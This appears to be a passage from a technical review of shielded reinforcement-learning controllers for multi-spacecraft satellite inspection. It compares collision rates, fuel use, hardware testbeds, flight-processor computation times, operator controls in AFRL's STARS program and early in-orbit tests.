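The result also supports the view that the filter is responsible for most of the collision avoidance in the team of spacecraft that Dunlap and colleagues trained, but the tasks are too different for the 15% figure to apply there.

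Even when the copies were safe, they used the second deputy poorly, taking nearly the same photographs from nearly the same place. Stephenson and Schaub suggest that the second camera helped mostly by capturing a few points at the edge of the first one's view. With the shield on, the pair finished about a quarter sooner than one deputy but used 77% more delta-v.

### Two deputies trained together

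Stephenson and Schaub trained a policy in a team of two so that the deputies would divide the work. The policy learned from both deputies' experience, and each deputy received the other's position and velocity. The deputies learned to fly different routes. Often one inspected the chief while the other flew a wider loop outside camera range.

Training the deputies together cut the collision rate without the shield from 15.0% to 3.6%, which is direct evidence that a policy can learn to keep them apart. The result does not show whether the deputies reacted to each other during close approaches or met less often because they took different routes. The remaining rate, about one collision in 28 inspections, is still far too high for a real mission.

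With the shield on, the collisions disappeared, down from 3.6% of cases, but the success rate fell from 96.3% to 93.3% because 6.8% of the inspections were still incomplete after ten orbits. An incomplete inspection is much better than a collision, since the operator can try again. Still, 6.8% is not a small share, and Stephenson and Schaub understate the effect here in concluding that the shield only slightly reduces performance when a policy has learned to avoid collisions.

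The delays may be concentrated in those cases, where the pairs probably got stuck. If the mean of 2.97 orbits counts each of those cases as ten orbits, the rest averaged about 2.5, only slightly more than without the shield.

The paper does not explain why the jointly trained policy ran out of time with the shield on. The shield is unlikely to be the only cause, because the copies trained alone never ran out of time with it. The jointly trained policy apparently learned in a simulation that executed its burns as requested, so it may have had no useful response when the shield kept changing them. Alternatively, one deputy may have repeatedly blocked the path the other needed. Training with the shield on would test the first explanation, and a record of cancelled burns in the failed runs would help test the second.

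Other researchers are also studying how safety measures can reduce performance. In *Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues warn that overly conservative policies can make close operations inefficient, and use reinforcement learning to improve a barrier method for spacecraft with limited fuel. In *Safety and Performance Considerations in Shielded Autonomous Spacecraft Tasking*, a journal article of August 2026, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub examine how shields affect the performance of learned policies, but for Earth-observing satellites rather than inspection satellites.

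The second deputy brought little benefit for this chief. The shielded pair trained together took longer than a single shielded deputy and used 43% more delta-v. Stephenson and Schaub reach a similar conclusion for small, roughly spherical satellites. They expect joint training to matter more for a complicated target such as a space station, where deputies need to view it from different directions.

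### A policy for one team size

The jointly trained policy works only with two deputies. Its network has 37 inputs about the deputy's own state, the chief and the task, plus six for each teammate's position and velocity, for a total of 43 with two deputies and 61 with five. Adding a deputy therefore requires a new network, whereas the number of direction-based inputs used by Dunlap and colleagues is the same for any team size.

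Stephenson and Schaub argue that operators will know the team size well before launch and that it will be small. Operators could therefore train one policy for each possible size. Training a single-deputy policy took two to four days on 32 processor cores, so this is practical for small teams. Losing a deputy during the mission is harder to handle. The survivors would have to switch to a policy for a smaller team, while the shield continued to treat the failed deputy as an obstacle.

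The policy trained alone can run on any number of spacecraft because it ignores its teammates, and the shield can also handle any number. A team could therefore keep the single-deputy policy and rely on the shield to keep the spacecraft apart, but the benchmarks test no more than two deputies. With three or more copies heading for the same position, the shield would have to intervene more often, and the time-outs of the jointly trained pair show that safe deputies can still fail to finish.

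### Less fuel than continuous thrust, in a different task

Stephenson and colleagues compare their shielded single deputy with the one in *Safe Spacecraft Inspection via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Discrete Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024). Van Wijk and colleagues trained one continuously thrusting deputy in eight experiments, with each safety constraint alone, with all of them and with none. Their filter uses a discrete barrier function, which limits how much the safety margin can shrink from one control step to the next, rather than its rate of change at every instant. The filter helped the policy learn in fewer steps, but some constraints increased fuel use.

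| Design | Delta-v | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and drifts, with the shield | 2.6 m/s | 2.9 orbits |
| Continuous thrust, across the experiments | 12.86 to 26.00 m/s | 0.59 to 0.63 orbits |

The shielded deputy used 10–20% of the delta-v and took nearly five times as long. Drifting surely accounts for some of the saving, since a deputy that takes more time can let natural motion carry it between viewpoints. But the tasks also differ in ways that affect both delta-v and time.

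In the 2023 task of van Wijk and colleagues, the predecessor of the 2024 study, the deputy starts 50 to 100 m from the chief with its camera already in range, while the shielded deputy starts anywhere within 1 km and may have to fly closer first. The 2023 coverage model also has no range limit or eclipses. With Stephenson and Schaub's 60° light limit, only a quarter of the model's sphere would be well lit at any moment instead of half, and lighting every point around the chief's equator would take two-thirds of an orbit instead of half.

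The two groups also count fuel differently. The 2023 study adds the thrust on the three axes, so an equal thrust on all three counts as 1.73 times its actual magnitude. Stephenson and colleagues use the actual magnitude.

The rewards differ even more. In the 2023 study, the penalty for using 1 m/s of delta-v is about 1% of the reward for inspecting every point, compared with 20% for the shielded deputy. The 2023 training also discounts future rewards by 1% every ten seconds, so a point inspected one orbit later is worth only about 0.2% as much. The shielded deputy's discount is 0.01%, apparently per second, which leaves more than half of the value after an orbit. Regardless of thrusters, these rewards strongly favor fast inspection in the 2023 study and saving fuel for the shielded deputy.

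The three-deputy example of Dunlap and colleagues shows that continuous thrust does not by itself require 13 to 26 m/s, although those deputies shared the work and had a higher fuel penalty. To measure how much fuel burning and drifting saves, researchers would have to train both designs from the same starting positions, with the same lighting, fuel measure and rewards.

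## Tests on physical vehicles and flight computers

All the inspection results so far come from simulation. Each physical test covers only part of the system, and none shows whether a filter can keep two physical deputies apart. Figures without a named source are calculations from published values.

### One quadrotor flying as a deputy

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) runs a caged flight area, the LINCS lab, where quadrotors imitate spacecraft. Software calculates the deputy's path in orbit, including the effect of Earth's oblateness, and shrinks it to fit the cage. A quadrotor flies the scaled path while a motion-capture system tracks its motion.

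Dunlap and colleagues flew one deputy at a time in their demonstration. In the three experiments described below, they divided distances by 65 and times by 10, so the 10 m separation from the chief became 15 cm and an orbit took about ten minutes.

The spacecraft filter enforced six constraints from the 2023 list: separation from the chief, the keep-in distance, the speed limit and three velocity caps. It had no Sun constraint, no passive safety and no constraint between deputies. A separate lab filter, designed for quadrotors, kept the vehicle away from the cage walls and would also have kept it away from other quadrotors.

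The cage was too small to test all six constraints. At this scale, the 1 km keep-in limit is 15 m from the centre, but the quadrotor came close to a wall at a simulated position 50 m from the chief along both x and y. The speed limit at that position is about 0.35 m/s, so the 1 m/s velocity caps had no effect either. Only the separation constraint and the speed limit could have changed a command.

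The team flew every experiment with the policy and filter receiving the simulated state. They then repeated three with the quadrotor's measured state:

| Controller | Spacecraft filter | With the simulated state | With the measured state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | off | quadrotor followed the path closely | erratic thrust; lab filter intervened near a wall |
| Controller aimed at the chief's centre | on | deputy stayed 10 m away, but the quadrotor came closer | both came closer than 10 m |
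| Learned policy | on | filter often enforced the speed limit | lab filter intervened near a wall |

In the last experiment with the simulated state, the filter saved 10 m/s of delta-v, but the deputy missed some inspection points. The policy had been trained without a filter.

The attempted collision is the most direct test of the separation constraint. When the filter used the simulated state, it could not correct the quadrotor's tracking errors because it had no information about the quadrotor's real position. When it used the measured state, which gave it that information, the deputy still crossed the boundary, which would mean a collision in orbit. Dunlap and colleagues do not state how far inside the boundary the deputy went.

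The deputy then stayed near the boundary instead of continuing to the centre. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the barrier condition, which requires h to rise again once it is negative. However, their formula for h contains the square root of the remaining gap, which is not a real number when the gap is negative. The recovery must therefore depend on how the software handles a negative gap, which they do not explain.

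Scaling also magnified the measurement errors. An error of 1 cm/s in the lab became 6.5 cm/s in the simulated orbit, about 30% of the speed allowed at contact distance. The policy was trained to make one decision every ten seconds but made five per simulated second in this test, which probably added to the erratic thrust. Dunlap and colleagues suggest using barrier functions that allow for disturbances. A larger separation would also help.

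### Three deputies, one of them physical

Lei and colleagues used the same lab to test their two-layer planner, which sends three deputies to 20 viewpoints about 300 m from the chief. One deputy was a quadrotor and the other two were simulated. "Stability" in their title refers to how well the team kept performing as conditions became more realistic, which they measured by points visited, time and distance. They did not prove stability mathematically.

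| Result | Simple simulation, 50 runs | Detailed simulation, one run | Testbed, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints visited | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Time | 1,106 ± 126 s | 1,720 s | 1,485 s |
| Distance travelled | 10,720 ± 1,772 m | 11,473 m | 12,962 m |

The detailed simulation added Earth's oblateness and a safety filter. The testbed run took 34% longer than the average simple simulation but 14% less time than the detailed one, so the quadrotor does not explain the extra time. The team travelled 13% farther in the testbed than in the detailed simulation. Each was run only once, and the difference is smaller than the standard deviation of the 50 simple runs, so it could easily be due to chance.

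Fuel use was a larger problem than the gap between simulation and hardware. In the simple simulation, the deputies used 383 m/s of delta-v. Even if this is the total for all three, they averaged about 128 m/s each, more than six times the 20 m/s cap in the 2023 list. Lei and colleagues had not trained either layer to save fuel.

The filter required 50 m between deputies, with slack, but this constraint never became active in the testbed run, where the deputies stayed apart because of their routes. Lei and colleagues nevertheless write that the filter helped prevent collisions. The planner's training had discouraged sending two deputies to the same viewpoint, but that does not stop their paths from crossing. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, AFRL's January 2025 account of the program behind these tests, reports that in an earlier planner study a collision was almost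 certain when two viewpoints were less than 250 m apart and the deputies' paths were likely to cross.

The filter intervened to limit speed, but the deputies still exceeded the 3 m/s limit several times. Some of the excess came from the quadrotor oscillating around its targets, because scaling turned these small movements into bursts of speed.

Therefore, neither study tested filtering between deputies. The STARS account includes a photograph of two drones flying around a simulated chief but gives no separation measurements for that flight. The closest physical evidence is still Wang and colleagues' test with four ground robots, which did not involve orbital motion.

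### What air vehicles cannot reproduce

Quadrotor tests show how a controller responds to delay, noise and imperfect tracking, but the orbital motion is only simulated in software. The natural outward acceleration at 100 m from the chief, scaled to the cage, is only 0.0005 m/s², about one twenty-thousandth of the gravity that the rotors must overcome. Any real orbital effect on the quadrotor would be too small to distinguish from its own corrections.

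Long drifts are even harder to reproduce. A quadrotor cannot physically test passive safety because it falls without thrust, while a spacecraft keeps moving. The quadrotor can trace a calculated drift, but not precisely enough over several orbits. A velocity error of 1 mm/s in orbit, enough to move a parked deputy 18 m per orbit, corresponds to only 0.15 mm/s in the cage.

Quadrotors also disturb each other in ways that satellites do not. *Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates* (2024) simulates small drones as a cheaper test platform, with a model that includes air drag, the effect of flying near the ground and the downward airflow from other drones. When two quadrotors fly close together, that airflow could push one off course and make a spacecraft filter look worse than it is.

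The LINCS tests also leave out the main difficulties of observing another satellite. Software determines which points are in sunlight, so no camera is tested in glare or deep shadow. The motion-capture system measures positions from outside, whereas a deputy in orbit would have to estimate them with its own sensors. Those estimates could be less accurate in poor light, and two deputies might calculate different distances between themselves.

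A vehicle floating on air bearings can reproduce more of the motion. In *Dual-Actuation Emulation of Scaled Relative Orbital Dynamics on a Free-Flyer*, Krantz, Roque and colleagues (2026) use propellers to apply scaled orbital accelerations to such a vehicle, while its gas thrusters stand in for the spacecraft's thrusters. They divide distances by 100 and times by 50, so a 100-minute orbit takes two minutes. At a simulated distance of 100 m, the outward acceleration is about 0.008 m/s², about 16 times as large as in the quadrotor cage.

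When the vehicle followed a closed relative orbit, its gas thrusters barely fired and the propellers supplied the orbital acceleration. A deputy in a parking orbit should also barely fire its thrusters, so the setup could help test a fuel filter that switches to such an orbit. So far, Krantz and colleagues have used one vehicle, moving in two dimensions, with a conventional controller.

*Digital and Robotic Twinning for Validation of Proximity Operations and Formation Flying* (2025) compares testbeds by their sensors, distances and realism of motion, and concludes that no single one can test every type of navigation over a full approach. A team would need at least one test with real cameras and lighting and another with physical orbital accelerations.

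### Computation times on space processors

The policy and filter must also run fast enough on a spacecraft's computer. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues timed both on three commercial NVIDIA boards and one radiation-tolerant processor, the Unibap iX10, in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024). They used one deputy and the same six constraints as the quadrotor tests. Typical times below are interquartile means.

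| Software | Commercial boards, typical | Commercial boards, longest | iX10, typical | iX10, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.8–1.3 ms | 5.3 ms | 0.02–0.03 ms | 0.16 ms |
| Barrier filter alone | 2.8–6.9 ms | 148 ms | 0.12 ms | 0.42 ms |
| Policy and barrier filter | 2.4–4.6 ms | 15 ms | 0.14–0.15 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Discrete barrier filter alone | 14–36 ms | 579 ms | 4–15 ms | 60,000 ms |

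The iX10 ran C++ code, while the commercial boards ran Python and passed messages between programs, so the table does not compare the processors fairly. Adding the policy could save time on the commercial boards, because without it the filter received random commands, which needed correction more often.

The STARS account gives maximum times "well below 2 milliseconds" on both types of processor, but in the published tables even the typical time for the policy and filter together exceeds 2 ms on the commercial boards. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that all versions except the discrete filter can run ten times per second, but the 148 ms case is also too slow for that. It would still be fast enough for the multi-deputy study, where the filter runs once per second.

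The discrete filter is a more serious concern because it needs a slower type of solver, which the team stopped after 60 seconds in the worst cases. In that time, a deputy 100 m from the chief would travel 24 m at the speed limit. The team recommends the ordinary barrier filter and expects that a better solver could make the discrete one much faster.

All of these times are for a single deputy. By the earlier estimate of solver work, a central filter for five deputies needs about 290 times as much work per iteration as the single-deputy filter. At that ratio, the time on the iX10 would rise from 0.12 ms to about 35 ms, which is still fast enough. The commercial boards would need 0.8 to 2 seconds, but this estimate is probably too high because much of their time may go to Python and messages instead of the solver. A separate filter for one deputy in a team of five would need only about three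 times as much work as the single-deputy filter.

The team did not test a radiation-hardened processor, the type best suited to long missions. According to the STARS account, these processors are often a decade or more behind ordinary computers. The solve times for the short-burn shield come from benchmark simulations, not from a flight processor.

### What operators can control

The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS) program was a three-year AFRL effort to combine learned control, safety filters and human supervision. According to AFRL's *STARS*, each of these goals constrains the others. In the program's design, an operator supervises the spacecraft without approving every command and can override the policy with scripted commands.

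The team found that operators could direct the filter more easily than the policy. They had hoped to let operators change the balance between goals such as speed and fuel during a mission, but the method was not ready, so operators choose from several trained policies instead. With the filter, they can change limits, rank constraints by priority and turn constraints on or off.

This flexibility requires checks because the constraints depend on each other. If an operator extends the keep-in distance from 1 km to 5 km, the braking that the filter can rely on falls from 0.078 to 0.065 m/s², since natural acceleration is stronger farther out. Unless the software updates that value, the filter will overestimate the deputy's braking by about 19%. An interface should therefore recalculate the related constraints before it accepts a new limit.

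The program's training experiments also confirmed that a policy can come to depend on the filter if interventions don't reduce its reward. One remedy is to penalize each intervention.

AFRL connected the policies, filter and operator interface in the LINCS lab. The STARS account reports that the combined system exceeded expectations, but gives no measurements for the whole system and leaves testing with experienced operators to future work. The interface shows a timeline of when and why the filter intervened, but there is no evidence yet that this helps operators recognize when to distrust a policy.

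### Tests in orbit

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an orbital test in which several deputy spacecraft inspect a satellite using learned controllers and a safety filter. An unpublished test is possible, particularly in a military program.

The closest result involves a single robot. In *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to control the position and orientation of Astrobee, a free-flying NASA robot inside the International Space Station. They describe this as the first demonstration of its kind in orbit.

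*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (2025) reports that a reinforcement-learned policy flew the Astrobee robot through simple manoeuvres but did not match the robot's standard controller. The paper leaves rendezvous and close approaches to future work. The test shows that a policy trained on the ground can control a real robot in weightlessness, but it took place inside a cabin, so it did not cover long orbital drifts, sunlight on a camera or avoidance of another spacecraft.

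Spacecraft can inspect satellites autonomously without a learned policy. According to the STARS account, the Orbital Express mission flew around and inspected a satellite autonomously in 2007. Two years earlier, after a series of faults, NASA's DART spacecraft had accidentally hit the satellite it was approaching.
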